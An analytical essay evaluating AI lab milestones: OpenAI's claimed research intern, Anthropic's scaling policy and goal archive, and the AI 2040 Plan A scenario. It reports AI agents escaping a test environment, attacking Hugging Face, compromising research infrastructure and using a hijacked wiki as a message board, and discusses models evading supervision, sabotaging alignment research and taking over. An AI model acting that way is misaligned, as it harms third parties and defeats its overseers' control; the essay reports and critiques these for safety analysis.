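On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of building an AI research intern. It defined an intern as AI that can do "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including tasks that would take a skilled person a few days.

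The most quoted piece of evidence was that by mid-August OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. An agent-workday is eight hours of agent running time, and it counts the same whether the agent fixes a serious bug or achieves nothing. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported the figure as more than three days of research output for every human day, which is a much stronger claim.

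OpenAI's success rates are more relevant. The company used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, counting only tasks whose outcome it could establish. Success rates generally rose between January and July for tasks of several lengths. But people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Those tasks are much shorter than the few days in the definition. OpenAI also never said how often a system must succeed at multi-day tasks, or with how much help, to qualify as an intern.

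Other signs suggest that the agents are useful. Fewer researchers were asking colleagues for technical help, and one team had stopped holding office hours. Researchers were running more experiments than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, though OpenAI notes that they also had much more computing power. People still set the research priorities, judged which ideas and results to pursue, and decided whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

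All this makes it fairly believable that OpenAI has a system that fits its definition. The definition is easy to meet, though, since it would cover an agent that completes a few multi-day tasks with frequent help.

### Setting the goal and marking the result

Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) makes the obvious criticism, that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the grade. Nobody outside the company could check the work. (Anthropic grades its own published goals too.)

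The complaint about the definition needs some qualification. The length of the tasks was public in March, and Pachocki had already said that they would be specific ones, so OpenAI didn't invent the definition in September to fit the result. But March was almost five months after the announcement, and by then he was calling the explosive growth of coding tools a clear signal that the company was on track. Defining a milestone is much less risky for a forecaster who can already see roughly where things are heading.

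The late definition also affected the result. By Brown's standard, OpenAI had its intern in July. Another reasonable definition of "intern" would require agents to finish most multi-day research tasks without help. If OpenAI had promised that in October 2025, it would probably have had to report a miss, given how often people intervened in much shorter tasks.

Gear Live suggests watching whether better models arrive faster than before. OpenAI would find it harder to grade itself generously on this measure, but more computing power could also speed up releases. An outside evaluator with access to the company's records could judge progress better, as METR's study of Anthropic showed, at least where the company doesn't redact the evidence.

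OpenAI has time to avoid the same trouble with the automated researcher, but the wording of that goal has already loosened. In October 2025, Pachocki spoke of a fully automated researcher that could deliver larger projects autonomously. The following June, Altman and Pachocki (2026) wrote in *Built for broad benefit* that by March 2028 AI systems may be doing "a significant fraction of our research" in tandem with people. OpenAI could arguably claim that today, since its agents already run for three times as many hours as its researchers work.

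### What a capability milestone leaves untested

OpenAI wants an automated researcher partly because it expects one to help with alignment. Altman and Pachocki believe the company can't make enough progress on alignment without AI systems working alongside its researchers. For automated research to make AI safe, AI systems must be good enough to do research, people must be able to tell whether the resulting alignment work is sound, and that work must keep up with the capabilities the same systems help advance. The intern milestone tests only the first of these conditions.

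Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that automated research will make AI safe. They might think OpenAI was 85% likely to build an automated research intern by September 2026 if that is true, and 80% likely if it is false, since people who expect automated research to end in disaster also expect AI to get good at research. OpenAI's success should then raise their confidence to about 52%. A miss would have lowered it to about 43%, or perhaps not as far, because slower progress in AI would also have left more time for alignment.

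In the same announcement, OpenAI said that it does "not yet know how to safely get all the way to aligned, full RSI". RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors. OpenAI also said that it can't assume safety work will keep pace.

OpenAI had good reason to say so. In July 2026 a large group of its agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 20 July OpenAI shut down a service it used for training, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It also paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. Agents had also taken over a German wiki and used it as a message board. Kahn reports that OpenAI had failed to disclose this. The company called the wiki episode "an instance of misalignment".

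In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) explains the Hugging Face attack as a failure of generalisation. As trained, the agents didn't manipulate people, but they took other actions that went against the spirit of values they had learned in other settings. When OpenAI launched Superalignment in 2023, it named two assumptions that might break down as models improved: that good behaviour in training would carry over to real use, and that models couldn't detect and undermine their supervision. The attack counts against the first assumption. Pachocki also finds models' written reasoning less and less reliable for monitoring, so the second looks weaker too. Both assumptions were very good candidates for signposts, but OpenAI never said what would show that either was failing, or what it would do then.

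The incidents are strong evidence that OpenAI can't yet leave its agents to do research unsupervised. They are weaker evidence against the larger claim, because an agent that misbehaves in one setting may still produce alignment research that people can check. Pachocki also says GPT-6 Astra, then the company's newest model, is significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6. But he credits advances OpenAI had worked on for a long time and doesn't say how much automated research contributed.

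Kahn considers Pachocki's case for continuing circular because it answers the dangers of powerful AI with more powerful AI. Leike had conceded in 2023 that using AI to solve a problem created by building AI was "somewhat crazy", though he thought it was the best plan available. The argument isn't strictly circular, since each generation of models could help people check the next, provided people can trust the help. A more specific worry is that automated research may speed up capabilities more than alignment. Pachocki himself writes that current methods generally improve easily measured abilities faster than hard-to-measure ones, and alignment is hard to measure.

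OpenAI could publish some evidence on this fairly soon. It sorted its agents' work by phase, such as designing, building and analysing, but didn't separate safety research from the rest. A week after joining OpenAI, an employee introduced *Research acceleration* on LessWrong and hoped safety organisations would publish similar data to show which kind of research was speeding up more.

Leike's old timetable included a goal that the new one lacked, which was to know how to make an automated researcher trustworthy a year before having one. OpenAI now has an automated intern and is building the researcher, while Pachocki writes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. An outsider would probably judge that Leike's 2025 checkpoint was missed, and his excuse about weak models is much less convincing now that OpenAI says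 its models can do research.

### What an alignment milestone would have to measure

Leike's greatest worry was that nobody would know how aligned a model was. He imagined a company that could earn a billion dollars a week by releasing a model. A few experts are uneasy, so the company waits a week and then another, but their tests remain inconclusive and the pressure to release grows. He thought the way to avoid this was to become very good at measuring alignment. He also told AXRP that his own team wasn't independent enough to audit OpenAI, and that it is easy to convince yourself of what you have an incentive to believe.

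A milestone to match the automated researcher could therefore build on the audit of hidden goals described earlier. In this invented example, an independent institute takes OpenAI's strongest model each year and trains a different hidden flaw into each of 20 copies. Some copies quietly sabotage the alignment research they work on. One OpenAI team looks for the flaws with the help of automated researchers, and another team of the same size looks without them. OpenAI predicts that in March 2028 the team with automated help will find at least 16 of the 20 flaws, and at least four more than the other team.

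Comparing the teams would show whether automation is helping. Using the newest model each year would show whether alignment methods are keeping up with capabilities. A team that finds 16 flaws in 2027 and 9 in 2028 would be falling behind even if its methods had improved. The institute would have to keep the test models secret because, as Leike told 80,000 Hours, developers must not train a model on the methods they use to check it. A model trained on those methods may learn only to pass the checks.

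OpenAI would also have to say what it will do if it misses a milestone. It might promise not to let automated researchers help train their successors until a later test succeeds. That promise should cover all of its models, because when OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August 2026, other models were using about 85% of the freed computing power within a week.

As with the earlier audit, success on planted flaws would not guarantee success on natural ones. Suppose a pass is 80% likely if automated research will make AI safe and 30% likely if it won't. A pass would then raise confidence that it will from 50% to 73%, and a miss would lower it from 50% to 22%.

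## Anthropic: from pause conditions to publicly graded goals

Unlike OpenAI's deadlines for capabilities it wanted, Anthropic's best-known milestones concern capabilities it fears. In September 2023 it published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of "if-then" commitments. If a model can do a certain dangerous thing, then Anthropic will hold it back until certain safeguards are in place. The "if" half is known as a tripwire, because crossing it should force a response before anyone gets hurt.

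These commitments were triggers, and the 2024 plan to buy time relied heavily on them. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced many of them with nonbinding goals with target dates. It also keeps a public archive of how each finished goal turned out.

### How the tripwires worked

Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). For instance, a model that could significantly help someone with basic technical training make a biological weapon required ASL-3 safeguards. These included classifiers, which are AI models that screen users' questions and the main model's answers, and stronger protection against theft of the model. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined until it had a better idea of what more capable models would be like.

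Under its 2023 policy, Anthropic would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its safeguards fell behind, according to a passage quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the AI policy institute GovAI, describes how an exception to this commitment widened. At first it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a catastrophe. From October 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones.

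One trigger did lead to the promised action. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 became the first model to require ASL-3 safeguards, after evaluators found that it might help novices build bioweapons, according to *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*. Anthropic activated the safeguards, but in the same month it narrowed the security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders. It argued that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting past the safeguards, and that few employees could steal a model anyway. That may be right, but narrowing the standard in the month it took effect invites some suspicion.

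### Anthropic grades its own theory

The policy depended on several assumptions about how Anthropic, its rivals and governments would behave. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) reported which of them had proved correct.

Anthropic had hoped that the policy would push its own staff to build safeguards faster, and concluded that it had. It had also hoped that other companies would follow. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have adopted one. But rivals were more willing to copy the format than the promise to pause. California, New York and the EU now require developers to publish such frameworks.

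Anthropic expected the thresholds to be clear but found them "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out. The results were still ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

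This undermined the final step of the theory, in which clear evidence of danger would persuade governments to act. By February 2026, Anthropic thought that safety had not yet gained meaningful support in the US federal government.

None of these hopes had a number or a date in 2023, so Anthropic could choose when to say they had not been met. It still deserves some credit for saying so, since few planners publish a list of their own failed assumptions.

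An ambiguous tripwire can still be useful if the developer treats the threshold as crossed whenever it can't show otherwise, which is roughly what Anthropic did in May 2025. Anthropic could do this because ASL-3 safeguards were achievable at reasonable cost. The next levels would have been far more expensive. Anthropic cites a RAND report that found the highest standard of security for model weights was "currently not possible".

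Williams and Freund point out that this gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold. One of the policy's thresholds covered models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but admitted that ruling this out required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed the threshold. There is no evidence that Anthropic misjudged the model, but outsiders can have little confidence in a threshold when the company deciding whether a model has crossed it has an incentive to say no and relies partly on subjective judgment.

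### What replaced the pause

Anthropic's main argument for the change was that one company can't keep the world safe alone. If it paused while others went ahead, it argued, the least careful developers would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) therefore separates what the company will do regardless of what its rivals do, such as ASL-3 safeguards, from what it recommends for the whole industry, such as security strong enough to stop state-backed thieves.

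Holden Karnofsky led the work on the new version. According to thezvi's summary, Karnofsky thinks binding commitments are a mistake because nobody yet knows enough to choose them wisely, and a company may end up bound to something that doesn't help. Anthropic's new Risk Reports assess the danger from its models every three to six months but cannot block a release, which Karnofsky considers an advantage, according to a second post by thezvi. Their writers have less reason to play down a risk if admitting it doesn't stop the company's work. That is a good reason to expect honest reports, but under this arrangement even a very alarming report has no automatic consequence.

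Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. If it has a "highly capable" model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good. As thezvi notes, these commitments leave out the most likely situation, a close rival with weaker safeguards. Anthropic has since added that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

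Both promises depend on what counts as "highly capable", which Anthropic defines by a threshold for automated AI research. It introduced a threshold of this kind in October 2024, split it in two in March 2025, returned to a single one in February 2026, clarified it in April and revised it in July. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), there are two ways to cross it:

- Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers, at no more than five times the cost.
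- AI progress doubles, automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. The doubling is relative to both the expected rate and the fastest sustained rate seen before AI contributed much to research.

Doubling means making two years' progress in one. If effective compute normally grew ninefold a year, it would have to grow 81-fold in a year. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". METR's October estimate of a largely AI-driven doubling at Anthropic comes very close to the second description. Whether it qualifies may depend on the meaning of "substantially attributable", which Anthropic decides.

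### Did Anthropic break a promise?

An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. In thezvi's view, this doesn't excuse Anthropic, because people had relied on its promises when deciding whether to support it or work there.

Anthropic's own staff had encouraged people to treat the policy as binding. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, once told a critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, recalls employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to drop it, but that the company should still answer for having made the promise.

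In its defence, Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, and it announced the change before it had to choose between pausing and breaking its word. Williams and Freund prefer this to leaving in place a promise the company wouldn't honour. Their first reaction was fairly negative, but they came to see the new reports and goals as partial compensation. They also think Anthropic gave the impression of a binding commitment and failed to correct it. The critics are right about that, whatever the legal status of Anthropic's right to revise the policy.

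The dispute produced one proper forecast. Hubinger had predicted a substantial chance that Anthropic's commitments would eventually force it to pause, and Habryka set up a prediction market on the question. By April 2026 the market stood at about 0%. People who had expected competition to weaken the commitments, including Yudkowsky, had predicted better. thezvi has offered a test in the other direction, promising to publicly admit error if Anthropic ever pauses for an extended period at significant cost. It is good for a critic to do this, but he should say how many weeks count as "extended".

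### The Frontier Safety Roadmap, goal by goal

Anthropic's new goals are in its Frontier Safety Roadmap. They cover security, safeguards against misuse, alignment and policy, and the company describes them as ambitious but achievable. The table is based on Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), the archive of goals it has finished, changed or retired. In the table, red-teaming means attacking your own system to find its weaknesses, in this case "jailbreaks", which are ways of getting around a model's safeguards. Claude's Constitution is the document that sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave.

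| Goal, with Anthropic's original wording | Stated confidence | Target date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data retention: write "a comprehensive internal report" on how changes could improve safeguards | High | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March; on 5 May Anthropic decided not to set a follow-up goal |
| Long-term security: have "selected and begun 1-3 project(s)" | High | 1 April 2026 | Two projects under way by 2 April |
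| Secure research environment: "an inventory of needed components and preliminary analysis of costs and timelines" | Not stated | 15 May 2026, moved to 30 September | "Broadly achieved", with little work on physical security |
| "Provable inference": a prototype that ties a model's outputs to "a specific set of model weights" | Not stated | 30 September 2026 | Prototype built and running on real traffic; Anthropic now calls it "inference verification" |
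| Policy: "a set of ambitious policy proposals" for managing AI risks globally | Not stated | 1 July 2026 | Declared complete on 8 July |
| Red-teaming: a method that "matches or exceeds the current collective abilities" of outside jailbreak hunters | Moderate | 1 January 2027 | Finished on 6 October 2026; matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 comparisons |
| Constitution, first part: keep it up to date and run "a systematic oversight process over our training data" | Moderate | 1 October 2026 | Kept up to date; routine oversight process dropped after it found nothing new |
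| Constitution, second part: assess models' alignment and "thoroughly red-team our alignment arguments" | High, but moderate for the parts using interpretability | 1 October 2026 | Assessments done, red-teaming less extensive than intended; Anthropic retired the whole goal on 19 October |

The red-teaming goal was the best test of all the goals. Anthropic called it a research problem on which progress might be hard to predict, so success wasn't assured. It compared its automated system with people who had entered its bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding jailbreaks. Across eight questions and three generations of classifiers, the system won 23 of 24 comparisons and tied the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks or months.

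The test differed slightly from the goal. The goal covered chemical and biological weapons, but Anthropic reported results only for biological ones. Anthropic also promised a report comparing the two sets of findings, but has so far published only a summary, with a longer post to follow.

The success is mixed news for Anthropic's strategy. The company wanted better red-teaming to stay ahead of attackers, including state-backed ones. But if its AI can find in two days what takes people weeks, attackers with similar AI may soon be able to do the same. Anthropic would then need to fix jailbreaks faster than others find them, and the goal didn't measure whether it can.

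Anthropic moved the deadline for its secure research environment ten days before it was due, saying that the staff and money would do more good on a broader security goal. It added that early discussions had left it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years, "when powerful AI may be developed". For outsiders assessing the company's strategy, this scepticism is much more useful to know about than the new date, because it is evidence that a possible defence may not be ready in time. By October the company was more hopeful, at least about running finished models in isolated environments.

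The Constitution goal shows how hard it is to learn from a check that finds no new problems. Anthropic checked a sample of its training data for conflicts with the Constitution and found nothing that its existing reviews had missed. A later check flagged nothing. These results could mean that the data were fine or that the process couldn't detect the problems. Anthropic could have distinguished these possibilities by planting bad examples in the sample and counting how many the process caught, but it doesn't report having done so.

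### The goals still open

On the Roadmap itself, Anthropic (2026) listed five goals as of 19 October:

- By 15 December 2026, publish a policy proposal on how governments can support independent evaluators who work inside AI companies.
- By 1 January 2027, build a system that investigates attempted cyberattacks with little or no human involvement.
- By 1 January 2027, move towards "eyes on everything", meaning central records of all critical AI development, with AI searching them for suspicious behaviour by people or models.
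- By 15 January 2027, publish a proposal for targeting the pace of AI development, or explain why not.
- By 1 July 2027, complete a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements.

Anthropic can miss its goal about pace only by saying nothing. "Moving towards" complete monitoring is also very easy, although the company asks for comprehensive records in its longer description.

The list contains no goal for alignment. When Anthropic retired the Constitution goal, it said it would take more time to consider which alignment goals are most effective. For now it has kept only a plan to publish updates to the Constitution within 90 days of deploying models trained on them. Like OpenAI, Anthropic currently has dates for many things but none for solving alignment, the problem its strategy most needs to solve.

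### What the record can and can't count against

Almost all of these goals are deliverables, so a late data-retention report would have shown little except that Anthropic was slow or busy. Even the red-teaming success is weak evidence about whether its approach to AI safety is sound. If Anthropic was 70% likely to build the system whether or not its approach will work, the likelihood ratio is one, and the success should not change anyone's confidence in the approach.

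The Roadmap does contain a few predictions. The most important is that it is "plausible, as soon as early 2027" that Anthropic's AI could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams. As worded, this prediction can't be proven wrong, because even if nothing of the kind happens by 2028, Anthropic can say that it was plausible. A probability would fix this, for example a 40% chance that an outside evaluator finds the threshold crossed by 30 June 2027.

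Anthropic then makes a less noticed prediction, that it will have accomplished most of its goals by the time research is automated. Because this concerns the order of two events, it remains testable even if both dates slip. It also bears directly on an assumption the plan depends on, that safeguards will be ready before AI research outpaces the people supervising it. If Anthropic's models cross the threshold while its monitoring still has gaps, the plan is behind. METR's estimate suggests this could happen quite soon.

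Even then, meeting the goals might not be enough. In thezvi's view, none of them addresses the central danger of automated research, which is that AI systems improve themselves so fast that they outsmart everyone. This is slightly too harsh, because good internal monitoring might catch a model sabotaging the training of its successor. But Anthropic could meet every goal on the list and still not know how to align a much more capable system.

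The confidence levels could also be more useful. Anthropic was highly confident of the two easiest goals and moderately confident of the red-teaming, which seems sensible. But "moderate" could mean 50% or 75%, and there are too few goals to judge the company's calibration anyway. If it gave a percentage for every goal, outsiders could start to assess its calibration within a couple of years.

### Revising goals in public

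Anthropic writes the goals, decides whether it has met them, and can change them at any time. Williams and Freund object that the company is in effect grading its own homework. Anthropic says it will try not to weaken a goal just because it can't meet it, but outsiders can rarely tell whether a goal changed for that reason or because the company's priorities did. Either reason could explain why the security project was moved in May.

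Anthropic originally committed to publishing changes to the Constitution within 90 days of "relevant internal updates". In July it made an easily overlooked revision, which it called a clarification: the 90-day period now starts when it deploys a model trained on the new version, which can be later. Similarly, in 2024 it completed a round of safety evaluations three days after the three-month limit, then extended the limit to six months. It argued, quite possibly correctly, that rushing evaluations made them worse.

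The reply to these criticisms is that anyone can check the record. The archive preserves the old wording next to the new, with dates and reasons, and Anthropic itself disclosed both the unfinished red-teaming of its alignment arguments and the late evaluations. A lenient grader can use the archive to pass the company on everything except the Constitution goal, while a stricter one can use it to point out that the secure research environment came four and a half months after its first deadline, that physical security got little attention, and that the policy proposals may have been a week late. OpenAI's critics had no such record when the company declared success on its research intern goal.

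But an archive shows only changes in wording and dates, not whether the 24 red-teaming comparisons were fair. Anthropic also withholds parts of the Roadmap from the public to protect trade secrets and avoid helping attackers. All full-time employees can read the unredacted version, which is a real check, though they also have reasons to want the company to look good. Anthropic has recently agreed to embed independent evaluators. Letting them grade the next set of goals, against criteria they had approved beforehand, would remove most of the objection to self-grading with few drawbacks.

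## AI 2040 Plan A: a plan that depends on governments

Anthropic can meet most of its goals on its own, but the AI Futures Project needs two governments to carry out its plan. In July 2026 the group, which had earlier published *AI 2027*, released a second long scenario, *AI 2040*. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to stop racing, inspect each other's data centres and delay superintelligence until 2040. According to the group's announcement, superintelligence would otherwise have arrived in 2030.

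*AI 2040 Plan A* describes itself as "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction". Its authors don't expect governments to adopt the plan, but they predict what would follow if governments did. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that individual Plan A authors put the chance of adoption at 3% to 15%.

### The chain of steps

Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, explains how it is supposed to work in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Each step depends on the ones before it:

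1. AI dominates the American presidential election of 2028. In 2029 the new president proposes joint regulation to China, and China accepts.
2. The two governments take control of the supply of new AI chips and trace the existing ones, mostly through sales records and the enormous size of the data centres. The authors estimate that they could locate 98.5% of existing chips.
3. The chips go to licensed data centres that both sides can inspect. The monitoring technology doesn't exist yet, but would take one to two years to prepare.
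4. After an initial pause in training, the two countries raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities from the early 2030s. Companies have to reveal their algorithms, though not their model weights.
5. In the mid-2030s they pause again, with AI at about the level of the greatest human experts, and use it to solve alignment.
6. Around 2040, once people are very certain that the AI systems are aligned, governments give them the final say over such things as nuclear weapons. People still decide policy. Superintelligence follows soon afterwards.

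The missing 1.5% of chips could supply a secret project. Alexander reports that such a project would need more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. In a discussion under thezvi's *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* (2026), a defender of the group's modelling estimated about a 10% chance that a secret project would surpass top human experts undetected before 2040, and about a 50% chance that the agreement would dissolve or badly decay by then.

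Multiplying that by the authors' estimated chance of adoption gives a probability of between 1.5% and 7.5% that governments will adopt the plan and keep to it until 2040. This range doesn't account for whether anyone solves alignment in the meantime. The recommendation may still be right, since every alternative might be worse, but with odds this low, we will probably never be able to test most of the scenario's predictions.

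### Advice that nobody takes

If governments ignore Plan A and AI causes a catastrophe, its supporters can say they warned everyone. If governments ignore it and nothing terrible happens, they can say the world took a risk and got lucky. If governments adopt it and it fails, they can blame the implementation. Any of these replies might be correct, but with all three available, almost no outcome would count against the recommendation.

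Plan A distinguishes its recommendation from its predictions, which shows where to look for claims that could fail. Some of the predictions depend on things people can check now, such as whether anyone can trace chips. The recommendation assumes that a deal is "plausible enough to aim for" and that the default course is very dangerous, and evidence could count against either assumption. It is much harder to tell which details of the story are recommended and which are predicted. Richard Ngo, who helped critique drafts, complained that readers can't easily separate what the authors want from what they included for realism. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, replied by pointing to a supplement that sorts the details into the two groups.

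The scenario also treats the American and Chinese governments differently. In an interview for Lawfare's *Scaling Laws*, Daniel Kokotajlo said that it assumes the US government does what the authors recommend. China acts in its own interests and tries to thwart America when it has reason to. So the scenario examines whether China would accept an American offer, but not whether an American president would make one.

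### Scenario scrutiny

*AI 2040 Plan A* is written as a story partly to test its own proposals. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* defines this practice as writing a plausible, detailed future in which the writer's policy makes things better, and seeing where the writer gets stuck. At each point the writer asks what happens next, and whether everyone has already done whatever best serves their interests.

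Someone writing a scenario for the strategy of beating China to AGI has to decide what America does with its one-year lead while China races to catch up. Some possible answers, such as attacking Chinese data centres, are alarming enough to make the goal look less attractive. A law that makes AI developers liable for harm may prevent some dangerous releases, but it does little to help a company that suspects its own model is misaligned and has a rival two months behind. The group accepts that such a law could still be worth having as part of a larger package.

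Writing Plan A as a history exposed a fault in it. The plan called for a pause before either country had superhuman coders, but the agreement relied on verification technology that nobody had built. The revised plan adds a crash programme earlier in the story to develop that technology. RAND's planners would have called the technology's availability an assumption that needed a shaping action. Writing a history also forces planners to decide the order of their measures, which the American governance proposals examined by Narayanan and colleagues rarely did.

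The AI Futures Project admits that a plausible success story isn't enough to show that a policy is good. It compares the story to the blueprint a builder submits with a bid, which is reasonable to require but no reason to award the contract. People also tend to overestimate the likelihood of anything they have imagined in detail, and it is hard to show in a story which details are essential or how confident the writer is in each.

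A more basic limit is that the writer decides how every test in the story turns out. The inspectors in AI 2040 find the chips because the writers chose that outcome. AI 2040 supports the 98.5% figure with a separate analysis, but the story adds no evidence for it. Scenario scrutiny is therefore good at finding assumptions and can replace a vague argument about why a policy would work, but it can't replace an experiment or a milestone that could be missed in the real world. A commenter on the group's post also doubted that asking what serves each government's interests works for leaders like Trump, whose choices often seem to follow ego or whim.

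In *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, Larsen (2026) argues that nobody has publicly worked through a rival plan as a scenario in nearly as much depth as Plan A, and would like others to do so. This is a fair challenge to critics, and to Aschenbrenner in particular, whose plan included nothing to do if the government stayed out.

### Rules for a company if governments do little

Plan A does have a fallback of sorts. One supplement, the Alignment Roadmap, is a rough draft of advice for "Plan C", in which governments do much less and a responsible AI company leads its rivals by 1 to 12 months. It is a set of decision rules with four phases:

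- Preparation lasts until AI roughly triples the effective labour going into AI research.
- In the second phase, AI is capable enough to cause serious trouble and to speed up safety research a great deal. The company tries to limit the first and get as much as it can of the second.
- The company pauses when its AI systems become capable enough to take over AI development and safety research, supposing that they were also trustworthy. It spends most of its lead on making them so.
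- After the handover, AI systems manage the development of their successors.

The supplement also covers cases that differ from the expected one. A company with a large lead should pause earlier. If China is advancing mostly by stealing American models and algorithms, American companies may do best to slow to the speed China would manage alone, because they would give up almost nothing by doing so. A company can keep going if it trusts its alignment methods for somewhat stronger AI but hasn't finished preparing the handover. If alignment looks too hard, a company might stop and let others overtake it.

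These rules are triggers, and few published strategies have so many, but it would be hard to tell when some of them had been met. In November the AI Futures Project estimated that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. If progress depended equally on labour and computing power, tripling the labour would speed it up by the square root of three, which is also about 1.7. On that crude assumption, the preparation phase may already be over at Anthropic. The threshold for pausing is even harder to check, because it depends on what AI systems could do if they were trustworthy, which nobody can observe directly.

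The authors expect companies to break the rules anyway, by scaling too quickly and never deliberately choosing a moment for the handover. They think that even if a company follows Plan C, the most likely result is arguably that misaligned AI takes over.

### What would count against Plan A early

A reader of Astral Codex Ten asked how the ideal plan should change with the observed rate of progress. The authors haven't published a list of early observations that would count against Plan A, but one can derive several from their text. The thresholds and most of the dates below are invented for illustration.

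| What the plan assumes | Observation that would count against it | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Governments can trace nearly all chips | Investigators locate fewer than 970 of 1,000 chips chosen at random from factory records | End of 2027 |
| Verification technology takes one to two years | No system has withstood hired attackers who try to conceal a forbidden training run | End of 2028 |
| American leaders will want a deal | Neither main presidential candidate proposes a verified limit on AI with China | November 2028 |
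| China will accept inspections | China refuses to open any AI data centre in return for equal access to American ones | End of 2028 |
| There is enough time | AI automates research at a leading company before the two governments start formal talks | Whichever comes first |

The chip test would cost very little compared with a treaty. If 98.5% of chips can be accounted for, as Plan A assumes, investigators should find about 985 of a sample of 1,000. If more than 30 are missing, the hidden share is probably at least twice what Plan A assumes, and a secret project could go faster. The sample has to come from factory records because customers' own declarations would leave out smuggled chips.

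Missing the milestones in the first two rows would damage the plan's claim that a deal can work without trust. Missing those in the next two would show only that governments are unlikely to adopt the plan. In that case, an advocate could reasonably keep recommending Plan A, but should stop treating it as a plan people can rely on.

The last row is already worrying. AI 2040 Plan A sets its agreement in 2029, but its authors' November forecasts put a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Even if a crash programme on verification started in January 2027, it would finish between January 2028 and January 2029. The authors said they wanted something like Plan A soon and chose 2029 only because a story needs dates. Still, if their forecasts are right, the warning time may have run out, and a version of the plan for 2027 would have to rely on cruder ways of checking compliance.

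### What governments had done by December 2026

In Rodriguez and Cox (2026), an interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Kokotajlo also discussed smaller policies that would help, including chip tracking, limits on computing power and whistleblower protections. These are better early signs than a treaty because a government could adopt them within a year or two.

American policy has become more interventionist, though mostly at home. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let federal officials evaluate their new models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). In June, the Commerce Department moved against Anthropic's models. On 29 September, Trump and six companies signed a safety accord, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as a voluntary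 agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. The White House was considering whether to make it binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the administration's AI task force met the companies. Each must now form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports further dates in January for control standards and board reviews. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) notes that there are no penalties for missing the dates.

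These deadlines are easy to check, but they are for deliverables that have little bearing on Plan A, because an auditor hired by OpenAI won't let Beijing see what OpenAI is training. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance of a verified deal by the end of 2029. All six companies might be 95% likely to hire auditors on time if a deal is coming and 90% likely if it isn't, so seeing them do it should raise the reader's confidence only to 10.5%. Formal talks between the US and China on inspecting data centres would be far more informative. If talks were 80% likely by the end of 2027 if a deal is coming and 15% likely if it isn't, holding them would raise confidence to 37%, and their absence would lower it to about 2.5%.

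The evidence on relations with China is mixed and includes no offer of mutual inspection. At the India AI Impact Summit in February, the American delegation announced its "rejection of global governance", in the words of the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). However, *World does not want 'AI Iron Curtain', China's Communist Party mouthpiece says* (Tian, 2026) reports that after Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May, the Communist Party's newspaper described AI as a "new frontier" for cooperation with the US. By July, Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) was more pessimistic. Fear of catastrophe then put AI at the top of the agenda for the leaders' next meeting, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026).

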